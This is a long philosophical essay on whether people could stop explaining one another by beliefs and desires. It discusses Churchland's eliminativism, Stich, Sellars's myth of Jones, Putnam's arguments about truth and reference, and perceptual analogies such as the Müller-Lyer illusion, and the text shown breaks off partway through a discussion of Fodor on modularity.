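# Whether People Can Stop Seeing Others in Terms of Beliefs and Desires

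## Explaining people by beliefs and desires, and the proposal to stop

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by what they believe, want, hope, fear and intend. It takes no training, and adults do it constantly. Some philosophers think the practice rests on a mistake. Their view, called eliminative materialism or eliminativism, is that beliefs and desires do not exist and that a mature science of the mind will not mention them.

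A common answer is that people would keep explaining one another by beliefs and desires regardless. This answer draws on the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued that talk of minds will neither reduce to physics nor go away, and on psychologists who hold that humans are born with a "theory of mind", the capacity to attribute mental states to others and to predict behaviour from them. The full version, the reflex claim, is that people attribute beliefs and desires automatically, because of an innate capacity, and would continue even if they knew the attributions were false. Testing this claim requires knowing what people do when they explain one another in this way, and what exactly the eliminativists propose to abolish.

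### One explanation, taken apart

At ten past six a woman crosses the road to a grocer's and pushes the door, but it does not open because the shop shut at six. She crossed because she wanted milk and believed that the shop was open. Both the desire and the belief are needed to explain what she did, since she would have tried elsewhere if she had known that the shop was shut, and would have walked past if she had had plenty of milk at home. An onlooker who knew what she wanted and believed could have predicted the crossing before she stepped off the kerb.

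The shop was shut, so its actual state doesn't explain why she went there. She acted on what she believed, and her beliefs can be wrong. Her action also doesn't show which belief and desire led to it. She may have known that the shop was shut and wanted to read the opening hours on the door.

Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, wrote out the general principle, slightly simplified here: if a person wants p to be true, believes that q would make p true, and can make q true, then she will make q true, unless a competing desire or a better route to p gets in the way. In this case, p is that she has milk, and q is that she goes to the shop. The principle depends heavily on the "unless" clause. Adam Morton, in *Folk Psychology*, imagines someone who wants a small coffee and has coins for a machine that sells large ones. She could buy a large cup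 and drink half, buy one and sell half, or wait for another customer and buy half of theirs. All of these fit her belief and her desire. People still tend to guess right, which Morton explains by saying that they expect others to follow the line of thought they would follow themselves.

Philosophers call states such as belief and desire propositional attitudes, a term of Bertrand Russell's. The encyclopedia article *Content, Mental* explains that in "She believes that the shop is open", the verb gives the kind of state and the clause after it gives the content. Either can change without the other, as when she hopes or fears that the shop is open. Desires fit this pattern if reworded, so that wanting milk becomes desiring that she have milk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* defines belief as, roughly, taking something to be the case. The word in this sense implies neither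 doubt nor solemn conviction, and most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that there is a mug on the desk. A person can believe that the shop is open without having said so to herself.

Contents stand in logical relations, and people use those relations to predict. If someone believes that the shop shuts at six and that it is past six, we expect her to believe that it has shut, unless she is confused or distracted. Churchland compared this to physics. "Believes that p" takes a proposition, just as "has a mass of n kilograms" takes a number. The principles of folk psychology depend on relations between propositions in the same way that the law that a body of mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m depends on a relation between numbers. He found the parallel so exact that he could not understand why philosophers took until the late twentieth century to see that folk psychology is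 a theory.

### The story of Jones

Like any theory, the one that explains people by beliefs and desires could be false. That sounds odd because everyone seems to know at first hand that they have beliefs. If a sincere report of a belief guaranteed that the belief was there, eliminativism would be ruled out. Wilfrid Sellars attacked that guarantee in 1956 with an invented story about prehistory. Garfield (1989), in *The Myth of Jones and the Mirror of Nature*, judged it the half-century's most important piece of philosophical science fiction for the philosophy of mind.

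Stich and Ravenscroft (1993), in *What is Folk Psychology?*, retell the story. Our imaginary ancestors have words for public objects and their properties but none for thoughts. They act intelligently while talking themselves through a task, but also while silent, which is puzzling. A genius named Jones explains this by supposing that people have inner episodes, rather like speech, and that speaking aloud is only the last step of such a process. He teaches his companions to explain one another by this hypothesis. They then apply it to themselves, at first by watching their own behaviour. Jones applauds when their reports of their own thoughts fit their behaviour and frowns when they do not, and in time they can report their thoughts without watching themselves. They begin to say that each person has privileged access to his own mind.

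Jones is fictional, but this does not affect Sellars's argument, which is meant to show that people could talk about their minds exactly as we do, with the same confident self-reports, and still be using a hypothesis. Jones's episodes would explain behaviour as molecules explain the observable behaviour of gases. Sellars thought the hypothesis correct, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* describes him as reconciling thoughts with a naturalistic picture of the world. Stich and Ravenscroft draw out a possibility he did not stress, that Jones's theory might have been badly wrong, in which case every self-report in his vocabulary would be false.

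There is an obvious objection: no parent teaches a child any such theory, and no adult can state it. Morton reports an overwhelming consensus that an explicit theory of this kind does not exist. Defenders of the theory view reply that the knowledge is tacit, like a speaker's knowledge of grammar. That reply comes at a price, as Stich and Ravenscroft point out. What people tacitly have might be a set of rules for producing predictions, with no statements in it at all, and a recipe can work well or badly but cannot be false. (They allow that the rules might still presuppose something false.)

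The eliminativist can avoid this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, the argument needs only that people have a concept of belief and that the concept assigns beliefs certain properties, such as causing actions and being about things. If nothing has those properties, there are no beliefs. This seems right, and it means that the argument depends less on the word "theory" than Churchland supposed. It also helps to distinguish the practice of explaining people by beliefs and desires from any explanation of how people manage it. Hartner (2016), in *Folk Psychology Revisited*, finds the two confused in the opening pages of several of the best-known works on the subject. "Folk psychology" here means the practice.

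### Churchland's case

Churchland's eliminative materialism is the thesis that the common-sense conception of the mind is a radically false theory, and that a completed neuroscience will replace it rather than absorb it.

He started with things nobody can explain in terms of beliefs and desires, such as what sleep is for, what happens in mental illness, why some people are more intelligent than others, how a fielder runs to the spot where a ball will come down, and how the brain constructs a three-dimensional scene from flat images on two retinas. Learning was his best example. If learning is storing and rearranging propositional attitudes, it cannot explain how an infant comes to have them at all, since handling them is one of the skills children learn. Jerry Fodor would deny that children learn this skill, because he held that thought has a language-like form from the start.

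Churchland thought the history of folk psychology also counted against it. People once explained the wind by its anger and the moon by its jealousy. Over two or three thousand years, they have come to apply such explanations literally only to human beings and the higher animals, and even there they have hardly improved on Sophocles. The objection he pressed hardest was that folk psychology is isolated from the sciences. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience fit together into a single account of the human animal, but belief and desire have no place in it, and no reduction is in sight. He suggested that alchemy must have looked much like this while chemistry was taking shape. He concluded that any theory with such a record is a serious candidate for elimination, though he did not claim to have proved folk psychology false.

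The long list of things folk psychology doesn't explain is weak evidence against it. Horgan and Woodward replied in 1985 that a theory can be incomplete without being radically false. An explanation of why a woman crossed a road can be right even if it doesn't explain sleep. They also disputed the charge that folk psychology has stagnated, arguing that it has inspired fruitful research in scientific psychology. The retreat from animism is more relevant here than Churchland made it, because people did stop attributing wants and moods to things like the sea, at least when speaking literally. They may still have seen the sea as angry.

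Isolation from neuroscience is a harder objection to answer. Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes and effects rather than by what it is made of, say that looking for beliefs among neurons is like looking for a program's symbols in a computer's wiring. Churchland replied with a parody. An alchemist challenged by modern chemistry could say that being "ensouled by mercury" is also a functional state, defined as whatever makes a substance shine, melt under heat and combine with others in certain ways. No chemist could then refute him, but his theory would be as bad as before. The parody works against anyone who treats the move to an abstract level as proof that beliefs are real, but it does not show that they are unreal. Churchland also passes quickly over the fact that alchemists had limited control over their materials, whereas people predict one another correctly most of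 the time.

One popular argument against Churchland fails because it assumes the theory in dispute. Critics say that eliminativists refute themselves, because to assert something is to express a belief. Churchland responds with an example he owed to Patricia Churchland, in which a seventeenth-century defender of "vital spirit" makes the same mistake by arguing that anyone who denies its existence must be dead, and so cannot be saying anything.

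### Stich's case, and his retreat

Stephen Stich took a different approach to belief in his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*. He asked what a speaker does in saying what someone else believes. In the chapter *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich (1983) answers that the speaker makes a comparison. To say that the woman believes that the shop is open is to say that she is in a state with the same content as the one that would normally lead the speaker to say "The shop is open". In practice, the content only has to be similar enough, and how similar depends on the speaker and the occasion.

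His most memorable case comes from the chapter before it, *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*. Mrs. T, whom his family had employed when he was a child, was deeply shocked as a young woman by the assassination of President McKinley in 1901. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Shortly before her death she could still say that McKinley was assassinated, but she could not say what an assassination is, whether its victims die, or whether she had died herself. Nearly everyone Stich asked said that by then she did not believe McKinley was assassinated. But if the disease had erased only the memories around this one and left it intact, so that it would work as before if the others were restored, a psychologist interested in causes would find the same state before and after the illness, even though ordinary speakers say the belief has gone.

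In *Replies to Critics*, Stich describes everyday attributions of belief as vague, sensitive to context and relative to the observer. He had concluded from this that scientists who want to explain behaviour should classify mental states in some other way. He no longer finds that conclusion convincing, because research on biases in judgement and on how children come to understand minds is thriving, and it relies heavily on beliefs and desires. He had expected all serious psychology to turn into computational theory, and it did not. He is still puzzled by how these fields do so well with so loose a category, and he allows that they may turn out to be using some other notion under the same name. Even with that caveat, this is a large concession, and it also counts against Churchland, because many working psychologists still use the notion of belief, whatever neuroscientists may find.

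### What "eliminating" beliefs can mean

Even in 1983, Stich's proposal was milder than Churchland's. According to Stich (2011), in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, his official thesis was that scientific psychology should not invoke belief and desire, which does not imply that nobody has any. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on eliminativism illustrates the difference with weeds. Botanists have no use for the category because it depends too much on what people want in their gardens, but weeds still exist. So "eliminating" beliefs can mean just dropping them from science.

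The proposal can also mean denying that beliefs and desires exist. The usual comparison is with demons, which doctors stopped believing in once they found other explanations for the behaviour blamed on them. Physicists, by contrast, still believed in light after learning that it is electromagnetic radiation. Whether beliefs would be kept like light or rejected like demons depends on how much of what people suppose about them turns out to be true of something in the head, and philosophers don't agree on how much is enough.

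It can also mean that people stop seeing one another in terms of beliefs and desires. This would be a change in human habits, which neither a decision by scientists nor a discovery about what exists would bring about. Churchland thought that even if neuroscientists established that there are no such states, ordinary life might not noticeably change, since "old ways die hard". For the practice to disappear, people would have to learn the new vocabulary, become fluent in applying it to themselves, and use it in everyday activities such as shopping. He also imagined stranger routes. In one, a new kind of language without true or false sentences spreads across the planet in two generations. In another, implanted transmitters link people's brains much as nerve fibres link the two halves of a single brain, and speech dies out. He meant these stories to make life without folk psychology seem less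 inconceivable, and they may do that, but they are not evidence that human beings could live that way.

A neuroscientist could therefore stop using the word "belief" in her papers, become convinced that beliefs don't exist, and still see a woman on her way home as thinking the shop is open. Fictionalists would advise her to keep talking that way as a useful pretence. The reflex claim is only about how the neuroscientist sees the woman. By itself, it is no objection to Churchland's view that beliefs don't exist, and he could accept much of it.

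### The four parts of the reflex claim

The claim bundles together four assertions, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one of them for evidence for all.

1. Attribution is automatic: it starts without intention, runs fast, takes little attention and is hard to stop.
2. What people attribute is belief and desire, and not something simpler.
3. Attribution survives the knowledge that it is false.
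4. The capacity for it is innate.

An automatic process need not be innate. Literate adults can hardly look at a familiar word without reading it, though they had to learn to read. Churchland called folk psychology a "culturally entrenched theory", and a theory that people have practised since infancy might also become automatic. A fast, effortless response also need not have anything to do with beliefs. Stich and Ravenscroft mention the family cat, which anticipates which way a mouse will run, and the baseball crowd whose eyes jump to the hot-tempered manager when the umpire ejects his star player.

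People may not attribute beliefs and desires as often as it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) gives the example of John, who predicts that Betty will stop at a red light. He may reason that she believes stopping is safest, that she wants to be safe, and that people act on such pairs of beliefs and desires. Or he may simply know that most drivers stop at red lights. Daniel Hutto suspects that John relies on the simpler generalisation, and that philosophers and psychologists have exaggerated how often anyone thinks about beliefs. Even the closed shop example is ambiguous, because an onlooker could rely on the rule that people often try shop doors around closing time. Still, people can genuinely attribute beliefs without doing so automatically, as when a jury spends days considering what the defendant knew.

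The habit of explaining people by their beliefs can persist in a weak or a strong form. In the weak form, a reader whom Churchland had persuaded might keep explaining her neighbours this way because no other vocabulary is as handy, but she would do so by choice and could stop when a better one came along. The reflex claim requires the strong form, in which the attributions come back whether she wants them to or not.

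Nativists argue that the ability to explain people by beliefs and desires is innate, because nearly all children develop it on much the same timetable and from too little evidence to have learned it. Empiricists such as Alison Gopnik answer that children build and revise a theory of the mind much as scientists do. But an innate ability may not be permanent or irresistible. Newborns grip whatever touches their palms, for example, and lose this reflex within months. If infants are born with the concept of belief, it is still an open question whether an adult who came to think the concept refers to nothing could train herself to stop using it.

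## Putnam's argument that talk of minds will neither be reduced nor go away

In chapter 1 of *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argues that no science will find a property shared by everyone who believes a given thing. Many eliminativists would agree, and would take this as a reason to deny that there are beliefs. Putnam replies in chapter 4 that the same reasoning would also eliminate truth and reference (the relation between a word and what it stands for). Eliminativists would then lose logic, which depends on truth and which they want to keep.

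Putnam argues that intentionality "won't be reduced and won't go away". Intentionality is the philosophers' word for the way words and thoughts are about things. For example, the word "cat" refers to cats, a story can be about someone who never lived, and a woman can fear that there won't be any food in the house. Intentionality therefore includes meaning and reference as well as belief and desire. Reducing it would mean stating, in the terms of physics or computer science, what all the cases have in common.

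### The theory Putnam gave up

Putnam had once hoped for a reduction himself. *Interview with Hilary Putnam* (Vasilyev and Volkov, 2018) records a 2010 conversation in which he recalled how that hope began. In the 1950s he was teaching philosophy students at Princeton about systems equivalent to Turing machines, Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer. In a 1960 lecture he raised the possibility that such a machine could be a model of the mind, and he then defended the idea for some years under the name of functionalism.

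In his 1989 review of *Representation and Reality* for the London Review of Books, Ian Hacking compares the theory to tax software. Competing programs calculate the same tax bill by different routines on different machines, and a clerk can do it with a pencil. Putnam had thought of beliefs and desires as states of the brain's program. The woman who crossed the road for milk would have a formula meaning "the shop is open" in a "belief register" and another meaning "I have milk" in a "desire register", and a procedure using both would send her across the road.

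Putnam had argued that a belief could not be a chemical state, because creatures with different chemistry could share it. By 1988 he was using the same argument against his own earlier theory that a belief was a state of a program, because creatures with different programs could also share a belief. For example, a Thai speaker who believes that a "meew" is on the mat and an English speaker who believes that a cat is on the mat may have nothing in common that a computer scientist could specify.

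One of Putnam's several reasons is that we test beliefs against experience as a group. If someone tells you that a thief climbed in through a window with muddy ground beneath it, you expect footprints. If you then hear that the thief was on stilts, you expect holes of a different shape. What a person infers from a belief depends on what else she believes, so no fixed set of inferences goes with believing that the thief came in by the window. Even a definition can change while people go on talking about the same thing. Physicists used to define momentum as mass times velocity. When Einstein showed that the quantity conserved in collisions is not exactly mass times velocity, physicists concluded that they had been slightly wrong about momentum, not that they had been talking about something else.

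Another reason is that deciding what someone means takes judgement. Niels Bohr at first described electrons as circling the nucleus like planets, and by 1934 he held that they have no trajectories at all. Physicists still take him to have been talking about electrons both times. Chemists once thought that a substance called phlogiston left things as they burned, and the metallurgist Cyril Stanley Smith joked that phlogiston does exist and is what we now call valence electrons. But it would be too generous to take the phlogiston theorists to have been talking about electrons. Putnam thinks that judging how generous to be can take all the intelligence a person has, and that a theory of when two people mean the same thing would therefore have to include a theory of intelligence in general.

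Putnam's best-known reason is that what people mean depends partly on their surroundings. Hacking retells the story of a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers, which looks and tastes like water, is chemically different. In 1611 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam holds that the word "water" still meant something different on each planet, because people were using it for different stuff. If so, no description of what is inside a person's head settles what she believes. Hacking points out that the story relies on the details of Putnam's own theory of words for substances, though he expects more readers to accept the conclusion than the argument.

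These arguments count against every simple proposal to identify a belief with a state of the brain or its program. They are weaker as proof that all the ways of having a given belief share no property. Someone could argue that all the ways of believing that there are cats in the neighbourhood, each taken together with its surroundings, are equivalent under some very complicated relation. Putnam replies that no physically possible intelligent being could discover such a relation. He adds that a physical system fits so many abstract descriptions that it is unclear what would make one of them the right one. A relation that nobody can discover might still exist, but a science of behaviour could not use it.

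### Red things and games

Up to this point Putnam largely agrees with the eliminativists. Stephen Stich had doubted that there is any state that everyone who believes there are a lot of cats in the neighbourhood shares, whatever their language. Putnam says Stich is right about this, but disagrees with the eliminativists about what follows from it.

Putnam's first comparison is with the colour red. A red star, a red light and a red apple have no physical structure in common. The closest a physicist could come to finding a shared property is a tendency to give off or absorb certain wavelengths, or an enormous list of different structures joined by "or". Yet in everyday terms they share the feature of being red. Things can share a feature under one description of the world and not under another, and Putnam regards the everyday description as no less legitimate than the scientific one.

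Putnam prefers a second comparison, Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of the word "game". Some games have winners and losers, but ring-a-ring o' roses does not. Gladiators did not fight for their own amusement, and some games have only one player. Here it is strange to say, even in everyday terms, that the cases share one feature. People also use the word too flexibly for a philosopher to define it by listing all their criteria and counting anything that meets one of them as a game. Putnam thinks that "refers" and "means" are even more open-ended.

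Putnam's comparisons show that beliefs could exist even if nobody can find a scientific property they all share, just as chess exists although nobody can find one that all games share. But the comparisons don't show that beliefs are like games rather than witches. People who believed in witches also identified them by loose and overlapping signs, and there were no witches. Nobody disputes that chess matches take place, but eliminativists dispute that beliefs exist, so Putnam needs the argument of chapter 4 to show that beliefs are worth keeping.

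### What else would have to go

Putnam thinks the eliminativists rely on a single inference, that if the instances of something have no scientifically describable feature in common, the thing is a myth. He first applies it to chairs. A chair is a portable seat for one person, with a back, and a seat is something people make for the purpose of sitting on. If purposes are a myth, so is the idea that all chairs have something in common.

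The more serious case is truth. Suppose little Amos in Tel Aviv says in Hebrew that there are a lot of cats in the neighbourhood. To report what he believes, an English speaker has to translate his sentence, and in doing so she relies on the idea that two sentences can mean the same. The eliminativist objects that no science has room for that idea. But she also has to translate the sentence in order to say that it is true, or that his word "chatulim" refers to cats. The argument goes as follows:

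1. Eliminativists reject belief because science can find no property that all cases of believing a given thing share.
2. Science can find no such property for reference or truth either, and we cannot call sentences in other languages true without relying on sameness of meaning.
3. By the same standard, then, eliminativists should reject reference and truth.
4. Truth is the central notion of logic, which eliminativists want to keep.
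5. So they must either drop the standard or explain how logic can do without truth.

The first step fits some eliminativists better than others. Paul Churchland also complained that folk psychology explains too little and has hardly improved since antiquity, and someone who rejects beliefs for those reasons need not reject everything that science cannot define. But the point about translation still applies to Churchland. If nobody is ever in a state with the content that there are cats around, he needs to explain why Amos's sentence is about cats.

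W. V. Quine, whom Putnam regards as the pioneer of this line of thought, accepted the conclusion. He held that we can apply "true" and "refers" without trouble to our own language, or to a tidied-up part of it, but that we can apply them to other languages only relative to a scheme of translation, and that no such scheme is objectively correct. This position is consistent, but it means that whether Amos has said something true depends on which translation scheme we choose, as well as on the facts about the cats.

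### Tarski's definition of truth

Eliminativists who find this too high a price can try to define truth without mentioning minds or meanings. The logician Alfred Tarski showed how to do so for one formal language at a time. Putnam explains the method with an example from his friend Rudolf Carnap, a language of only two sentences, which we can call L₁. The definition is:

*S* is true in L₁ if and only if either *S* is "Schnee ist weiss" and snow is white, or *S* is "Der Mond ist blau" and the moon is blue.

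For languages with infinitely many sentences, Tarski gave rules that generate the truth conditions one after another. These definitions are harder to write out, but they work in the same way. They don't refer to what anyone thinks or means, which is why they appeal to an eliminativist.

Putnam thinks such definitions leave out too much. Under the definition, whether "Schnee ist weiss" is true depends only on how the sentence is spelled and on the colour of snow, not on what the sentence means. The definition also logically entails that "Schnee ist weiss" is true in L₁ if and only if snow is white. But "Schnee" stands for snow only by historical accident. If German had developed a little differently, the word might have stood for water.

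Putnam raised this with Carnap in the 1950s. Carnap answered that philosophers should treat languages as abstract objects and define each one by its rules of meaning, so that people who used "Schnee" for water would simply be speaking another language. Putnam was a new assistant professor and too much in awe of Carnap to continue. In the book he finishes the argument by asking how anyone would state those rules. One could try the following:

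L₁ is the language in which "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and "Der Mond ist blau" is true if and only if the moon is blue.

This picks out the right language, but it uses the phrase "true in *L*", where *L* can be any language. Tarski held that defining truth for all languages at once leads to paradoxes such as the liar's "What I am now saying is false". The alternative is to replace "true in *L*" with "true in L₁", which Tarski's method does define. But "'Schnee ist weiss' is true in L₁" then amounts to no more than "snow is white", and the rule becomes "snow is white if and only if snow is white". The rule no longer mentions *L*, so it holds for any language that contains those two sentences, whatever they mean in it.

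An eliminativist who gives up the claim to have analysed truth, and says only that Tarski's definitions pick out the right sentences, still needs a way to check that they do. Tarski's test is that the definition must imply, for every sentence of the language, a statement of the form "'*S*' is true if and only if *T*", where *T* translates *S*. The test relies on translation, which the eliminativist has dismissed as unscientific. This looks harmless when the language is one's own, because each sentence can serve as its own translation once the quotation marks are removed. According to Putnam, this is why Quine found truth unproblematic in his own language.

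### Truth as a device for removing quotation marks

Other philosophers treat the removal of quotation marks as the whole theory of truth. On this view, which goes back at least to A. J. Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic*, to say that "Snow is white" is true is just to say that snow is white. They hold that the word "true" does not name a property, so there is nothing for science to reduce or for the eliminativist to explain.

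The theory needs some refinement, because if you say "I am going to drive this car" and I say "That's true", I have not said that I am going to drive it. Putnam's main objection is that descriptions can succeed or fail. If I say that there is a radio in the room, the conventions of a community determine what counts as getting it right, and I cannot change them on a whim. The ordinary word for getting it right is "true". If truth is not a property, the eliminativist must name some other property that makes a description a good one.

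In place of truth, Richard Rorty proposed agreement with the standards of one's cultural peers, along with usefulness in coping with the world. Explanations by beliefs and desires often have both, so this does not help the eliminativist. Another proposal, closer to the spirit of science, is that statements should be reliable indicators. When a friend says "I am going to buy a car", I can treat the remark as a sign that she will probably buy one, much as I treat dark clouds as a sign of rain. Putnam cites Hartry Field's objection that reliability has no clear connection with the logical structure of sentences. Putnam adds that anyone who replaces truth with reliability can no longer justify classical logic by saying that it preserves truth.

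Logic allows us to join a hundred independent reports with "and" into one long report, which is true if all hundred are true. But if each report has a 99 per cent chance of being correct, the long one has only about a 37 per cent chance. The inference therefore preserves truth but not reliability, and someone who aimed only at reliable statements would have to explain why it is still a good inference.

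### Does the eliminativist refute himself?

Putnam's argument resembles the charge of self-refutation that Churchland answered with his parody of a defender of vital spirit who thinks his critics must be dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the sentence "there are no beliefs" contains no contradiction, so any conflict must lie between the sentence and the act of asserting it. An eliminativist can likewise accuse Putnam of assuming what is in dispute, by arguing that "true" and "refers" also belong to the old theory and that a better science will replace them along with "believes".

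The parody works well against vitalism because biologists have a replacement for it. They can explain breathing and speech by chemistry, and so can explain how someone without vital spirit can deny that it exists. Nobody has a comparable replacement for the concept of truth. Putnam once asked Churchland why eliminativists speak of "folk psychology" and never of "folk logic". Churchland replied that he did not know what the successor to the concept of truth would be. Putnam calls the answer honest, but adds that readers would hardly guess from Churchland's work that he was asking them to give up the classical notion of truth too.

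Paul Boghossian developed the charge of incoherence further in 1990 and 1991. He argued that any reason for denying that beliefs have content is equally a reason for denying that sentences have it, and that the ways of denying it to sentences presuppose a robust notion of truth. The eliminativist therefore ends up saying both that nothing has truth conditions and that certain statements about content are false. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey replied that his argument assumes that sentences get their meaning from truth conditions, which many eliminativists would deny. Those eliminativists would need another theory of meaning, and Devitt and Rey think the difficulty of building one makes eliminativism implausible but not incoherent.

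That seems the right verdict, and Putnam's 1988 conclusion is compatible with it. He calls it incoherent to reject beliefs because they do not reduce to physics or computation while keeping reference, which does not reduce either. He leaves his opponents free to try to reduce reference, an approach he attacks in the following chapters, or to look for a successor to truth. He says only that he does not expect such a successor to do any better than the programmes he has criticised until it is more than a vague idea.

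An eliminativist could also say that logic needs less than Putnam supposes. A mathematical logician stipulates what each symbol stands for and then works out which formulas are true under that stipulation. Tarski's definitions are enough for this, without any facts about what speakers mean. So the fourth step of Putnam's argument needs further argument if "logic" means the branch of mathematics.

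But people also use logic to judge one another's arguments, and for that they need the notion of meaning. An argument fails if a word changes its sense between the premises and the conclusion, and Putnam points out in chapter 1 that we cannot make this criticism unless we can tell when a word has kept its sense. To judge whether Churchland's own argument against beliefs is sound, a reader has to ask whether "theory" means the same thing applied to folk psychology as it does applied to alchemy. Until someone supplies a replacement for sameness of meaning, the reader has to use the notion Churchland wants to abolish, so it is indispensable for now, though it may not always be.

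### What Putnam kept

By 2010 Putnam had changed his mind again to some extent, telling Vasilyev and Volkov that he was a "liberal functionalist". He said that mental states were functional states "with long arms" that reach into the surroundings, and that he had only ever rejected the view that they are literally states of a program. Ned Block had persuaded him that the felt qualities of experience, such as how blue looks, may be identical with brain states. He did not extend this to beliefs, and still held that two creatures could share a belief while running different programs.

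Putnam also said that he agreed with much of what Daniel Dennett had written about beliefs, but not with Dennett's view that a word refers to something only relative to an interpretation. Putnam accepted that whether two words mean the same is a matter of interpretation, but he insisted that an interpretation can be right or wrong. This separates him from Quine, and the 1988 argument depends on it, because someone who thinks that translation has no right answers can accept everything in the argument about Amos and be untroubled.

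Putnam never thought that everyday talk about beliefs was a mistake. According to Hacking in the London Review of Books, Putnam originally wanted a single theory to cover both the brain and a person's embarrassment, without declaring the embarrassment unreal. He later gave up the idea that there is one complete and true description of the world. The comparison with "red" depends heavily on this change. If physicists are writing the only true description, a feature they cannot find looks suspect. But if there are several true descriptions, it can be true that a woman believes the shop is open even though the physicists' description leaves her belief out. Churchland, who wanted all the sciences of the human animal to form one account, would have seen the appeal to several descriptions as an evasion.

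Hacking doubts that either side describes everyday practice correctly. He imagines a woman who hears the telephone and remembers that it is probably her party's local organiser, wanting her to canvass. She cannot bear to admit that she will let him down again, and lets it ring. This account does not need the term "mental states", which Hacking traces to philosophers of the early nineteenth century. If he is right, the practice that Putnam showed to be hard to give up is wider and less orderly than the one eliminativists attack as folk psychology.

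### Needing the concepts and being built to use them

People might be unable to do without the concepts of belief and desire in two ways. Perhaps nobody can coherently give them up while still calling statements true and arguments sound. Or people might be built to apply them whatever they think of them. Neither implies the other. For example, nobody can keep accounts without the concept of a debt, but people are not born seeing one another as debtors. Conversely, the moon looks larger near the horizon even to astronomers, who have no theoretical use for the difference.

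Putnam's 1988 argument supports the first claim, at least until someone finds a concept to replace truth. It does not support the reflex claim, which is a version of the second, because the argument would be just as good if people attributed beliefs slowly, with effort, and only after years of schooling.

Two passages in *Representation and Reality* come closer to the reflex claim. In chapter 1, Putnam says that beliefs and desires are our oldest way of explaining how our minds work, and that people never stopped using it, however strong behaviourism became. That is good evidence that the practice is robust, but a useful habit could be equally robust. In chapter 5, he says that we undeniably "perceive one another as" thinking that the weather is muggy, or believing that someone will miss her train. This treats attribution as a kind of perception, which is an important part of the reflex claim.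 He does not say that the perception is innate, or that it would continue in someone who became convinced that there are no beliefs.

The book offers no support for nativism about theory of mind. Much of chapter 1 attacks Jerry Fodor's theory that all our concepts are built from an innate stock. Putnam objects that the human brain had finished evolving about 30,000 years ago, so evolution could not have provided for the concept of a carburettor. He also says he is sceptical of Noam Chomsky's innate universal grammar. The carburettor objection does not count against an innate concept of belief, since our ancestors had to deal with other people long before engines existed.

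The reflex claim is illustrated by a person who knows the physics of a flute and still sees a flute. This comparison appears in neither chapter 1 nor chapter 4, Putnam did not use it in the 2010 interview, and his 1988 argument does not need it. The comparison concerns what people see even when they know the physics, which an argument about what logic requires cannot settle.

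## Seeing a flute while knowing its physics

A flute is a tube, open at both ends, with a column of air inside it. (The hole that the player blows across counts as one of the open ends.) Blowing makes the air vibrate, but at an open end its pressure has to stay close to the pressure of the room. The slowest vibration that meets this condition at both ends fits half a wavelength into the tube, so the wavelength is twice the tube's length, L. Frequency is speed divided by wavelength, so if v is the speed of sound, the flute's lowest note has the frequency

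f = v/(2L).

Sound travels through air at room temperature at about 343 metres per second. A flute's effective length is slightly more than the distance between its openings, because the vibrating air extends a little past them. If that length is 0.66 metres, the formula gives 343/1.32, or about 260 cycles per second, which is very close to middle C. Opening a key shortens the vibrating column and raises the note.

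The calculation doesn't use the word "flute", and a piece of drainpipe with the same effective length would have the same lowest note. Yet a physicist who has just done the calculation still effortlessly sees a flute. According to the reflex claim, a neuroscientist who could trace every nerve impulse in the woman crossing the road for milk would also still see someone with beliefs.

### A tube, two lines and a sunset

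Physics leaves flutes out, but it is consistent with there being a flute on the table. If seeing beliefs in people were like seeing flutes, neuroscientists could leave beliefs out of their theories without giving anyone a reason to doubt that beliefs exist. Putnam would welcome this conclusion, since he said much the same about red things and games, but neither his examples nor the flute can show that beliefs are real. The flute also can't show whether people go on attributing beliefs after learning that the attributions are false, because physicists haven't learned that their statements about flutes are false.

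To support the reflex claim, we need a case where people still see something they know isn't so. The standard example is a drawing that the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer published in 1889. Two lines have the same length, but one has fins that spread outwards beyond its ends and the other has fins that fold back over it. The line with the spreading fins looks longer, even to someone who has just measured both. If seeing beliefs were like this, an eliminativist could be right that there are no beliefs and still see them in everyone she met.

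The sunset is a different case. People once believed that the sun goes round the Earth, and although astronomers persuaded them otherwise, the sun still seems to sink behind stationary ground. The sight is not plainly false, since the sun and the horizon do come together, but it is a mistake to take the ground as being at rest. If beliefs were like sunsets, people would accept the neuroscientists' account and rely on it whenever it mattered, but they would still say that someone thinks the shop is open, much as astronomers still say that the sun sets at six. Churchland could accept this outcome too.

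Experiments on perception can show how far an appearance persists despite what people know, and whether it also persists despite training. They can't show whether beliefs exist, as flutes do, or are illusory, like the apparent difference in length between the Müller-Lyer lines.

### What knowing does to seeing

A perceptual process is what the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn called cognitively impenetrable if its output does not change with what the perceiver knows or believes. Jerry Fodor called the same property "informational encapsulation" and made it central to his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. He proposed that each of the senses, as well as the system that picks out sentences in a stream of speech, depends on modules. These are specialised mental mechanisms that work fast, on a restricted kind of input, and largely independently of what else the person knows. *Susceptibility to the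 Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability* (McCauley and Henrich, 2006) lists nine features that Fodor gave to modules. One is that they cannot be switched off, so nobody can hear her own language as mere noise, even if she wants to. Another is that their outputs are shallow, so vision might identify a table by its shape but would not classify it as furniture.

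Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, held that perception involves inference but draws on very little of what the person knows. For example, the visual system needs assumptions about how solid objects relate to flat images on the retina to work out the objects' shapes. When those assumptions mislead, knowing that they do doesn't help. In *Observation Reconsidered*, Fodor (1984) wanted to show that scientists with rival theories can still observe the same thing, and his favourite evidence was the Müller-Lyer lines. Nearly everyone interested in psychology has heard that the lines are equal, and as Amir and Firestone (2025) recount in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, he asked why knowing this doesn't make them look equal. He concluded that the look of the world can be "peculiarly unaffected by how one knows it to be".

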